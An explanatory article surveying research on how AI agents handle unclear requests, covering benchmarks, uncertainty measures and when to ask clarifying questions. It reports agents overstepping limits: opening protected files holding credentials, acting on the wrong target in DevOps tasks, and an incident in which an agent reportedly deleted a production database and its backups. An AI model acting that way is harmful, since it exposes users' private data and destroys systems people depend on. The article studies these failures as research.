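# How AI Agents Decide Whether and What to Ask When a Request Is Unclear

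## What an agent can do with an unclear request

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task in several steps. The model reads the user's request, picks an action such as searching the web, running code or editing a file, reads the result and picks the next action, until it has something to hand over. Asking the user a question is another action it can pick. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the model's context, runs its tools and passes its questions to the user. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 models handle everyday tasks and gave each agent four tools: web search, a Python interpreter, a tool for asking the user a question and a tool for submitting the answer.

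People often give agents underspecified requests, which do not make clear what they want. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, gives "book a flight" and "optimize the code" as examples. An underspecified request is either ambiguous, so it supports two or more reasonable interpretations, or missing a detail the task depends on. *AM-Bench* (2026) divides these gaps into those in the goal, the context or a constraint. The user's intent is what the user wants done, including the parts the request does not state. An interpretation is a specific reading of the request that the agent could act on.

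Suppose an office worker tells an agent, "Add last quarter's sales to the report." "Last quarter" could mean the most recent calendar quarter or the most recent quarter of the company's fiscal year, which may not start in January. "Sales" could mean gross sales or net sales, which are what remains after returns and discounts. The request therefore has four possible interpretations, which could produce four different figures.

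### Why requests leave things out

Leaving details out of a request is normal and mostly harmless, because a speaker can omit whatever the listener can infer from the situation. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) notes that someone who says "She's from Boston" typically does not mean Boston, Georgia. For some tasks, a complete request is impossible. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of image generation, where a prompt that specified every object, texture and shadow might have to be as detailed as the pixels themselves. The paper argues that the problem is less how much users leave out than which details they omit.

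An agent knows less about the user's situation than a colleague does. Colleagues already know that finance reports by fiscal year, for example, but the harness or a file has to supply that fact to the agent. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study with 31 users, describes prompting an agent as a demanding recall task, partly because what is obvious to a person may not be obvious to the system.

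*Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) collects further reasons from behavioral research. People prefer a quick action with immediate feedback to slow planning. Fluent answers lead them to assume the model will work out whatever they left unsaid. They know much of what they want without being able to put it into words, and they have not yet decided some of it.

Some users don't know enough to say what they need. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers using a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. They examined 203 cases in which a researcher had rewritten a query after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of them, the final query contained information missing from the first. The sample includes only queries that failed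 at the first attempt, so it can't show how often this happens with requests in general.

### The options

The easiest thing the agent can do with the sales request is guess silently, inserting the figure for the most likely interpretation without mentioning the choice. The user loses no time if the guess is right, but a wrong guess still produces a result that looks finished. Wen and colleagues took a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with an inhaled drug and removed the mention of the operation. The agent's answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across their tests, the citations supported the claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked the references would have found little wrong. Agents can also act on silent guesses. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent running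 on GPT-4.1 shared a user's notes under the default "Full Access" setting, although the instruction suggested that the user hardly knew the recipient.

The agent can instead act and state its assumption, such as "I used gross sales for the calendar quarter." Song and colleagues found that most GPT and Claude models, except the smaller ones, tend to do this, while Qwen and Google's models often make assumptions without stating them. To illustrate the harm of unstated assumptions, they describe a traveler who relies on public transport and books a room before discovering that the plan assumes a car. Some agents cover several interpretations at once. When a parent asked how to limit a child's tablet use, a GPT model gave instructions for several devices, while Claude asked which device it was.

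Stating an assumption makes it easier to correct but no more likely to be right. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues compared, answers that stated assumptions lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap in the request. The researchers suggest that agents may notice mainly the severe gaps. If so, the comparison is unfair, because the answers with stated assumptions would come mostly from requests with severe gaps.

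The agent's third option is to look for the answer. The start date of the fiscal year is probably in a company file. Whether to use gross or net figures is the user's choice, so a search can't settle it, though the previous edition of the report would be good evidence. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) turns this difference into a routing rule in which the agent looks up facts, such as policy rules and account numbers, and asks the user about choices, such as refund methods and shipping speeds. A customer's order number is a fact under this rule, but often only the customer has it, so the agent may still have to ask for some facts.

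The agent can also ask a clarifying question, which takes the user's time and may delay the task. Or it can decline to act and explain why, which makes sense when no answer would help, such as when the agent has no access to the sales database. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) summarizes When2Call, a 2025 benchmark that scores whether a model calls a tool, asks a follow-up question or declines.

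An agent can combine these options. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, allowed an assistant to ask, state assumptions and guess in any combination, in the wording quoted by *SpecEval* (2025). An agent can also learn what the user wants by guessing. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that a user who sees a wrong result may correct it, and that the correction provides information just as an answer does.

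### The four steps of asking

An agent that asks well has to do four things:

1. notice that the request leaves something open;
2. choose a question;
3. decide whether that question is worth asking;
4. use the answer.

Each step can fail while the others work. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* cites research that found models often flag an ambiguity when asked about it, but otherwise answer the same request directly. Nor should a model ask about every ambiguity it notices. "She's from Boston" is ambiguous, but a question about it would waste the listener's time.

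The last step is to use the answer, and a clarifying question helps only if the agent can do this. Zhang and Choi gave models ambiguous inputs together with a clarifying question and its answer. GPT-3 produced the intended answer to ambiguous factual questions 41% of the time with this help and 23% without it. On ambiguous sentences for translation into French, one small model, LLaMA-2 7B Chat, got worse. It preferred the intended translation 43% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Zhang and Choi attribute this to the model's weak French.

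A clarifying question, such as "Gross or net?", is about what the user wants, while a request for permission, such as "May I overwrite the existing report?", is about an action the agent has already chosen. Permission to overwrite the report doesn't tell the agent whether to use gross or net, so an agent can stop often for approval without ever checking what the user meant. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build agents on Claude, distinguishes the two. Both reach the developer's program through the same function, but a clarifying question arrives under the tool name AskUserQuestion, while an approval request arrives under the name of the tool Claude wants to run.

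### Belief, entropy and expected utility

To decide whether to ask, an agent needs some way to judge how unsure it is and how much that matters. Most methods in this field base this judgment on probability and decision theory.

A belief is a list of the possible interpretations with a probability for each. The probabilities add up to 1. For the sales request, assume the following belief, with numbers invented for the purpose:

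| Interpretation | Probability p | −p log₂ p, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar quarter, gross sales | 0.4 | 0.529 |
| Calendar quarter, net sales | 0.2 | 0.464 |
| Fiscal quarter, gross sales | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| Fiscal quarter, net sales | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.846 |

Entropy, the total of the right-hand column, measures how spread out the belief is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

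Entropy is zero when one interpretation is certain, 1 bit when two are equally likely, and 2 bits when four are equally likely. At about 1.85 bits, an agent with four possible interpretations is nearly as unsure as if it considered them all equally likely.

If the user replies "calendar quarter", the agent updates its belief by ruling out the two fiscal interpretations and rescaling the probabilities of the others to add up to 1. Gross sales then has a probability of 0.67 and net sales 0.33, and the entropy drops to 0.92 bits.

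In a real system, the probabilities are estimates. Nobody can list every intent a person might have, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose a small set of candidate intents and score how well each fits the conversation so far. An intent the model doesn't propose gets no probability, however likely it is.

Entropy measures uncertainty but not what is at stake. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the user. The expected utility of an action is its average utility over the interpretations, weighted by their probabilities. If the right figure in the report has a utility of 1 and a wrong one has 0, inserting gross sales for the calendar quarter has an expected utility of 0.4. Now suppose the agent inserts both calendar figures, clearly labeled, and a user who wanted one of them would rate the more cluttered report at 0.8. The expected utility is then (0.4 + 0.2) × 0.8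 = 0.48, so inserting both figures is better than inserting only the most likely one.

One of the two measures can change without the other. If there were no returns or discounts last quarter, gross and net sales are equal. The agent's belief about what the user meant still has an entropy of 1.85 bits, but the calendar figure is now right with probability 0.6, and asking about gross or net would not help the user.

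All this assumes that the user has an intent for the agent to discover, which Jo and colleagues argue is often false. They say much machine-learning work treats the user as someone who knows the answer and merely failed to mention it, whereas people frequently work out what they want during a task. The office worker, for example, may never have thought about gross and net. A question would then prompt the worker to decide, while an agent that went ahead and wrote the report might settle the matter before the worker had considered it. Jo and colleagues test their point with qualitative examples using two existing methods, which illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. Assuming a settled intent seems safe enough for a sales figure, but much less so for an essay or a piece of life advice.

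### Removing details and simulating the user

Researchers need to know the intent behind a request to test whether an agent recovers it, so they often start with a complete task and remove information from it. For example, removing "gross" and "fiscal" from "Add gross sales for the last fiscal quarter to the report" produces the running example. An agent that follows the belief in the table will guess the original intent wrong.

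Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, remove details from long office, coding and tool-use tasks. A language model marks the removable pieces of each task and rates them for criticality (would the task fail without this?) and guessability (could an agent infer it?). The method prioritizes pieces with a high value of criticality × (1 − guessability), and either deletes a piece or replaces it with something vague, such as "the file". These ratings can be wrong, so Pu and colleagues also run agents on the reduced task several times and check whether they fail every time, sometimes or never. They start from tasks on which agents already do reasonably well, since otherwise a failure might have another cause. They also discard reductions that produce a different but complete task. For example, "find all users" is a clear request, even if the original asked for users aged 18 to 34.

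Pranav M R and colleagues apply the idea to detailed image descriptions. They split each description into small details, hide some of them, with important details more likely to be hidden, and rewrite the rest as a natural request. The assistant's score is the share of hidden details that appear in its final description. Artificial gaps might not resemble real ones. To check this for their own rewritten queries, Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to tell them from queries people had typed. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, slightly better than chance.

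In most of these experiments, a language model called a user simulator receives the true intent and answers the agent's questions in place of a person. Agents in *LHAW* question the simulator through a tool named ask_user. The simulator receives the original task and the pieces removed from it, answers questions about those pieces, and leaves everything else to the agent's best judgment.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user to train a model to ask questions. The simulator reveals a detail only in reply to a specific and relevant question, because with one that revealed details more freely, the model could earn its reward by asking generic questions and never learn to ask good ones. Song and colleagues aimed for realism instead. They modeled their simulator's writing style and feedback on records of real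 conversations, because a simulator more cooperative than real people could misrepresent how agents behave.

### Early work, 2022 and 2023

Two papers set much of this pattern before today's agents existed. They tested long-outdated models on single inputs, with no files to search or actions to undo, so their figures are of historical interest.

In *CLAM* ("clarify if ambiguous"), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) built 200 pairs of trivia questions, each with a clear version ("Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?") and an ambiguous one ("Where in England was she born?"). Their system first had a model judge whether a question was ambiguous, using a few labeled examples as a guide. If the model judged it ambiguous, it wrote a clarifying question. A second model, the "oracle", replied using the clear version, and the first model then answered the original question. The oracle was an early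 example of the user simulators that are now common. It gave a correct clarification in 99% of the trivia conversations that Kuhn and colleagues checked, but in only 68% on another dataset, where two things shared a name and the oracle's replies sometimes fit both.

*CLAM* raised accuracy across clear and unclear questions from 34% to about 54%. Telling the model to ask when a question was ambiguous achieved only 37.5%, because the model still rarely asked. Asking about every question did almost as well as *CLAM*, at 53.5%, when there was no penalty for needless questions. When each needless question lost a fifth of the credit for a correct answer, always asking fell to 48% and *CLAM* stayed at 54%. The paper describes the size of that penalty as arbitrary, but *CLAM* stayed ahead at every other value tested.

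*CLAM* asked whenever it detected an ambiguity. A year later Zhang and Choi divided the problem into when to ask, what to ask and how to respond to the answer. In their version, a system decides when to ask by estimating how much an answer would improve its result, not just by whether the request is unclear. If it can ask about only a limited share of inputs, such as 10%, it picks those where it expects the largest gain. Their method, INTENT-SIM, makes this estimate by simulating several possible replies from the user and measuring how much they differ. To write the question, they gave GPT-3.5 all the interpretations, and they proposed no new method for this step.

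## Kinds of gap in a request and how easily each is noticed

Whether an agent notices a gap in a request depends largely on the kind of gap. *AM-Bench*, a benchmark from October 2026, sorts gaps into six kinds by what they concern (the goal, the context or a constraint) and whether that information is ambiguous or missing.

The goal is the result the user wants, including what counts as finished. The context is what the agent needs to know to produce that result, such as which files, people or systems the request refers to. A constraint limits what the agent may do to produce it, such as which records it may open or which changes it may make without approval.

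Suppose the office worker's complete instruction would be: "Add gross sales for the last fiscal quarter, from the finance ledger, to the table in the board report. Don't open the payroll files." Weaker versions of this instruction can illustrate all six gaps:

| | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Sort out last quarter's sales for the board." The worker might want a figure, a chart or a written summary. | "Here are the ledger and the board report." The worker doesn't say what to produce. |
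| Context | "Add last quarter's gross sales to the table." The quarter could be calendar or fiscal. | "Add gross sales to the table." The worker gives no period and no source. |
| Constraint | "Don't open anything confidential." The worker doesn't say whether this covers the payroll files. | The worker never mentions the payroll files. |

Pu and colleagues, who remove details from complete tasks, classify the gaps differently, using four categories: goal, constraint, input and context. Constraints include thresholds, time ranges and selection rules. "List top customers" lacks a constraint because it doesn't say whether customers should be ranked by revenue or number of orders. Input is where the data comes from, such as a file path or a version number. Context is background knowledge, such as a company's rule that overtime pays 1.5 times the normal rate after 40 hours.

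The word "constraint" therefore means different things in the two studies, and findings about one kind of constraint don't carry over to the other. The result is wrong if a threshold is missing, but a missing prohibition can cause harm elsewhere without affecting the result.

### Which gaps leave a trace

An ambiguous request contains the words that make it ambiguous. An agent that considers what "last quarter" could mean will find both interpretations. A missing fact may not show in the wording at all. To notice what is missing from "Add gross sales to the table", the agent has to work out what the task needs and compare that with what the request supplies.

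A gap is easy to notice when the task has a place for the missing fact. An agent can't book a flight without a date, so the empty date field stops it. An agent that receives two files and no instruction has no obvious next step. A missing prohibition is harder to notice because the agent can finish the work without it. Of the six gaps, a missing goal should therefore be among the easiest to notice and a missing constraint the hardest, although both are omissions.

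Vague wording can also hide a gap by filling the place where a detail should be. Pu and colleagues compared three ways of removing detail. In one of their tasks, the agent is asked to color a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue and is given the exact color code. Deleting the detail leaves "Change the background color of top-header cells". The vague version adds "to a specific shade of blue", and the generic version adds "to an appropriate color". Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of office tasks with the detail deleted, 27.5% with generic wording and 19.2% with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a deletion may let them see that something is missing. The success rates fit this explanation but don't test it, because they don't measure what the agent noticed.

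Work on factual questions uses finer categories. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, distinguish four types:

- **A missing component.** "What's the capital?" doesn't name a country.
- **An undetermined reference.** "The Giants" could be a football team or a baseball team.
- **An undetermined perspective or level of detail.** The First World War may have broken out on different dates in the political and military senses.
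- **An undetermined standard.** The "best" smartwatches depend on what the buyer values.

If a user asks about the Giants, an agent can list the teams with that name and ask which one the user means. A request for a good smartwatch could involve too many standards to list, so the agent has to ask what matters to the buyer.

The same researchers had a language model look for such gaps in four widely used sets of test questions. It labeled 16% of the questions in one set and 53% in another as underspecified. These shares are rough because the model was right on only 71% to 77% of questions whose labels were already known. Still, gaps seem to be common in questions that people wrote or selected for tests.

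*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses three types of gap for programming requests: a missing goal, missing premises (the technical conditions that the code must meet) and ambiguous terminology. The team had GPT-4o rewrite each of 750 programming problems once for each type, which gave 2,250 unclear requests. Three senior software engineers then reviewed these requests, and the team discarded or rewrote about 12% of them.

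GPT-5-Coder, the best agent on these requests, asked questions in its first reply that covered 87% of the key points about the user's intent but only 66% of the missing premises. After further turns, it had recovered 95% of the premises. Technical conditions were thus easier to overlook at first than the overall aim. Li and colleagues also report that agents had particular trouble with ambiguous terminology. An agent can therefore miss a gap even when the wording contains a sign of it, for example by settling at once on a word's most familiar meaning.

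A request can also lack several facts at once. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the smallest number of unknown facts that would settle the answer, whatever their values. Suppose a player is trying to identify an animal that could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers is always enough to identify the animal, so the problem lacks three facts. The player may need fewer, since an animal with gills must be the shark.

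The models in this study recognized that information was missing but underestimated how much. On logic problems that lacked two facts, their guesses of how many were missing were too low about four times as often as too high. Across the tests, they often stopped asking questions before they had enough information. An agent can therefore notice one gap, ask a sensible question about it and still go ahead with another gap unresolved.

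### Sorting gaps by their consequences

A gap that is obvious in the wording may not matter. In one of Pu and colleagues' examples, the original request is to calculate each employee's total earnings from attendance data and salary rates. The reduced request omits the calculation but still specifies a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings", so an agent could guess what to do.

For this reason, Pu and colleagues also use their repeated trial runs, usually three per request, to classify reduced requests by consequence. They record which of the task's checkpoints the agent passes on each run. The pattern of passes and failures at the end is the run's final state. A request is:

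- **outcome-critical** if every run fails;
- **divergent** if at least one run succeeds but the runs end in different states;
- **benign** if every run ends in the same successful state.

Deleting details from 13 office tasks produced 233 reduced requests. If every run of a request failed in the same way, a language model checked whether the request had become a different task. Eighteen had become different tasks. Of the rest, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent and 15 were benign.

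Asking a question helps much more with outcome-critical requests than with divergent or benign ones. On a set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 14% of the outcome-critical requests when it couldn't ask, and on 70% when it could. Being able to ask raised success only from 73% to 77% on divergent requests, and from 90% to 100% on benign ones, a difference of two requests.

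The class of a request depends partly on the agent. On coding requests that Pu and colleagues had labeled outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. One agent may correctly guess missing details that another cannot, and these labels may not hold for newer models. An agent also cannot determine the class while it works, because assigning one takes repeated runs and a known correct result. It has to predict from the request and the files whether a gap will matter.

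### How 20 agents handled the six gaps

*AM-Bench* tests all six kinds of gap on the same 48 tasks, which come from two existing benchmarks and include scheduling meetings, reporting sales and setting file permissions. The researchers wrote a complete version of each task and one version for each kind of gap, making seven conditions. They ran five models (two from DeepSeek, two versions of GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), with three attempts at each version of a task, for a total of 20,160 runs, or 2,880 per condition.

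A run counts as complete if the agent produced the required result and carried out the required steps. It counts as compliant if the agent followed the rules in the complete version of the request, whether or not the version it received mentioned them. A run succeeds if it is both complete and compliant. The last column of the table is an estimate of what success would have been if the agents that asked had received answers.

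| Condition | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
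| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

When a request had a gap in its goal, agents mostly left the work unfinished. Some had responded correctly by stopping to ask, but nobody answered their questions, so they were usually scored as incomplete. GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, for example, had 112 runs with a missing goal in which it broke no rule but didn't finish, and it had asked for clarification in 55 of them.

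Agents used the most tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) when the gap was in the context: about 181,000 per run when the context was ambiguous and 166,000 when it was missing, compared with 107,000 when they had full information. The researchers think the agents may have spent the extra tokens finding and comparing possible sources. If so, the agents often noticed that something was unclear and searched for the answer instead of asking. Their success rate still stayed below 28%, so the extra effort didn't make up for the gap.

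When a constraint was missing from the request, agents completed the task slightly more often than with full information, but they followed the constraint in only 4.7% of runs. None of those runs completed the task, so the success rate was zero for every model in every harness. A user who checked only the finished product would have seen nothing wrong.

Agents asked in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal and 4.9% of runs with a missing constraint, which fits the idea that they notice a gap when it leaves them without a next step. For both goals and context, they asked more often about missing information than about ambiguous wording, so an omission isn't always harder to notice than an ambiguity. These rates also count requests for permission, so the rates for clarifying questions alone may be lower.

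How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. Averaged over the six gaps, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw, 10.7% in Codex, 9.5% in NanoBot and 8.5% in OpenClaw. The averages for the five models varied less, from 6.8% to 18.2%. A model that asks often in one harness can almost stop asking in another. The larger DeepSeek model asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw but only 3.0% in OpenClaw.

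Models that did well on complete requests did not always do well on incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest average success on complete requests but the lowest across the six gaps.

Because the agents' requests for clarification got no reply, the gains from asking are estimates. For each run in which an agent asked, the researchers replaced its score with the average score of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This assumes that the user supplies everything that is missing and that the agent uses the answer as well as if it had been in the original request. It also ignores any rule the agent broke before asking. The estimated scores for these runs are therefore probably optimistic.

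On these assumptions, answering the agents' questions would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only to 3.2% when a constraint was missing. The difference is mainly because agents asked less often about missing constraints. Their questions covered only 4% of the failures that full information could have fixed, compared with 37% when the goal was missing.

### Can an agent be blamed for breaking an unstated rule?

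It seems unfair to fault an agent for breaking a rule nobody told it about, and *AM-Bench* contains good evidence for this objection. In one task, the agent has to find three possible times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. The complete request forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets". The tool descriptions warn that these contain private information and credentials and that the agent doesn't need them.

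The missing-constraint version drops the ban and the warnings. It calls the packet the complete validation packet for the task and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The instructions for writing these versions allowed such invitations but didn't require them. An agent that opens the packet is doing what the request suggests, and a careful human assistant would probably open it too. The 0% success rate may therefore reflect both agents that overlooked a risk and agents that reasonably followed a misleading request.

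The objection is weaker when the constraint is ambiguous. That version of the scheduling request still forbids retrieving clearly secret material and tells the agent to decide whether it needs the readiness profile. The tool descriptions are also misleading in this version, since they present the profile and the packet as part of the final submission. But the agent has been warned that some material is off limits, and it could ask whether the packet counts. Across all 48 tasks, agents broke a rule in 53.4% of runs with an ambiguous constraint and asked in 5.8%. With full information, their compliance was 98.7%, which shows that they can follow clear rules.

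Exposed credentials do the same harm whether the agent was careless or badly instructed. Given the missing-constraint results, users can't rely on the agent to ask about a rule they forgot to mention, because nothing in the request prompts the question. It is safer to state the limits at the start, as the researchers advise, or to have the harness block access to sensitive material.

### Acting on the wrong target

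The objection is much weaker when the agent can see that several things fit the request. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, where a mistake can damage a system that people are using. They cite a 2026 incident in which an agent reportedly deleted a company's production database and backups while working on the test system, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

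Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or undoing a release. The researchers modeled the tasks on documented incidents, security flaws or the known behavior of tools. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, for a total of 2,208, by varying three things:

- **Intent** has four levels, from a fully stated action to one with little context.
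- **Target** has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius**, meaning how far the damage from a mistake could spread, has two levels.

The system and the correct action were the same in all 32 versions. Agents worked without asking for approval of individual actions, and a program compared the system before and after each run.

Across five combinations of model and harness, agents acted on the wrong target or went beyond the intended scope in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. An unclear target was the most harmful kind of gap. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe and correct. With the vaguest targets, only 8.6% were, and agents acted on a wrong object in 75.1%. They acted only a little less often than with exact targets, in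 59.5% of runs compared with 70.9%.

Unclear intent did less harm than unclear targets. The share of safe and correct actions fell from 50.9% when intent was clearest to 29.4% when it was vaguest. Agents were barely more cautious when a mistake could spread to shared or production systems, acting in 64.0% of runs compared with 65.5% when it would stay contained. Even when the target was named exactly, nearly a third of actions were unsafe or incorrect.

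Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but the pattern was uneven for intent. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, asked in 30% of runs when the intent was clearest, 63% at the third level and 50% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that when the target is unclear, the agent can put a specific question into words, such as which of four branches to delete. A vague intent doesn't suggest such a specific question, and a large blast radius indicates danger but doesn't identify a missing fact.

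This seems to conflict with *AM-Bench*, where agents asked most when the goal was missing, but in both studies agents asked most when the gap was easy to name. The *AM-Bench* requests left out the goal altogether, so the agent had little to act on. The vaguest DevOps instructions still indicated an action, so the agent could guess.

How often agents asked also depended on the model and the harness. DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% or 45%, depending on the harness. A small OpenAI coding model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex made asking a more obvious option, though they didn't test this. Two of their three models were small, and none of the agents needed approval to act, so the error rates don't predict how often stronger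 or supervised agents make such mistakes.

The table below lists the signs an agent could look for and the likely result of missing them.

| Gap | Sign it leaves | What tends to happen if the agent misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | A broad instruction, such as "sort out", that fits several results | The agent produces the wrong kind of result or leaves the work unfinished. |
| Missing goal | No instruction to produce anything | The agent stops without a result or invents a task. |
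| Ambiguous context | A name or phrase that fits several files, periods or systems | The agent searches at length, uses the wrong source or changes the wrong object. |
| Missing context | An empty place in the task, such as no source, recipient or date | The agent searches at length or chooses a value itself, and the result may look finished. |
| Ambiguous constraint | A limit of uncertain reach, such as "anything confidential" | The agent usually finishes the work but often breaks the limit. |
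| Missing constraint | Often none, or at most a file or tool that looks sensitive | The agent finishes the work and breaks the rule, and the result gives no hint of it. |

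## Judging from the request whether something is unclear

The cheapest way to check a request for gaps is to ask the model that will carry it out. Take "Add last quarter's sales to the report" again. A prompt can put the question to the model in four ways:

- **Direct judgment.** The model says whether the request is ambiguous.
- **Stated confidence.** The model chooses an action, such as inserting gross sales for the calendar quarter, and rates from 0 to 1 how sure it is that this is right. A low rating leads to a question.
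- **Checklist.** The model lists the details the task needs, such as the period and the type of sales figure, and asks about those it doesn't have.
- **Separate ratings.** The model gives one number for how unclear the request is and another for its confidence in the next action.

These methods need no access to the model's inner workings and no training, so a developer can use them with any commercial model.

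### Counting misses and false alarms

A detector can miss an unclear request or raise a false alarm about a clear one. Suppose two detectors each check 100 requests, of which 50 are unclear:

| | Selective detector | Detector that flags everything |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear requests flagged | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Clear requests flagged | 20 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Precision | 40/60 = 0.67 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
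| Recall | 40/50 = 0.80 | 50/50 = 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |

Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are unclear. Recall is the share of unclear requests that the detector flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is low if either is low.

On the 50 unclear requests alone, the detector that flags everything scores 100% and the selective one scores 80%, although the first can't tell unclear requests from clear ones. A test has to include clear requests to show this. Even then, F1 can be too generous to a detector that flags too much, because it doesn't count the clear requests a detector correctly leaves unflagged. When half the requests are unclear, flagging everything gets an F1 of 0.67, so a method has to score higher than that to be an improvement. If only 10 in 100 were unclear, flagging everything would score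 0.18, so F1 scores from tests with different proportions of unclear requests aren't comparable.

### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested separately whether models recognize ambiguous questions and how they respond to them. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them labeled ambiguous. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the other, they responded to the question, and another model checked whether the reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

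Most models recognized more than half of the ambiguous questions, often 60% to 80%. But when they had to respond to these questions, they typically answered more than 95% of the time instead of asking for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, but for no more than roughly 5% of the ambiguous questions.

The true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. Several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition was just a tendency to say "ambiguous". The second test also told the models to answer, which discourages questions. The models are also old; the newest is GPT-4.1. Still, a model that flags most ambiguous questions but asks about only one in twenty of them is clearly not acting on its own judgment. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answering over asking.

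Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages with each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But the passages didn't help the models recognize ambiguity, and the models asked clarifying questions even less often. Su and Cardie think the models treated the passages as a sign that the question was answerable. Agents could have the same problem, because they often search before deciding whether to ask, and a page that answers one interpretation may keep them from noticing the others.

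A fairer measure of direct judgment is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored questions by the probability that a model would answer "yes" when asked if they were ambiguous. Three open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters reached only 0.50 to 0.55 on text questions, so asking small models directly is little better than guessing. Larger models may do better.

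Changing the prompt may make an agent ask more or fewer questions without making it much better at recognizing which requests are unclear. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, a prompt that encouraged questions made agents ask often on both ambiguous and complete tasks. With a more conservative prompt, they asked fewer needless questions but often picked a default silently, especially when the request didn't say which measure of success to use.

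A model can also miss an ambiguity because it lacks the relevant knowledge. The snake in *The Jungle Book* has one voice actor in the 1967 film and another in the 2016 film, so "Who voiced the snake?" has two answers. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, point out that a model that knows only one of the films won't notice the second answer. They found that larger models knew more of the valid answers to ambiguous questions, but even the strongest fell well short of knowing them all. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know the company has its own fiscal year won't notice that "last quarter" is ambiguous.

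### Telling an unclear request from a hard task

An agent's confidence in its answer doesn't reliably show whether the request is clear. If the office worker asks for gross sales for the last fiscal quarter and the ledger is a stack of badly scanned pages, the agent should doubt its figure, but asking what the worker meant wouldn't help. If the ledger is a tidy spreadsheet and the worker asks only for "last quarter's sales", the agent may be very confident in a figure the worker didn't want. Comparing several answers from the same model has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues note that answers can vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model is unreliable.

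Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore has the agent give two ratings. At every step, the agent:

1. reasons about the situation;
2. rates its request uncertainty, u, from 0 to 1 and explains the rating;
3. chooses an action;
4. rates its confidence in that action, c, from 0 to 1 and explains that too.

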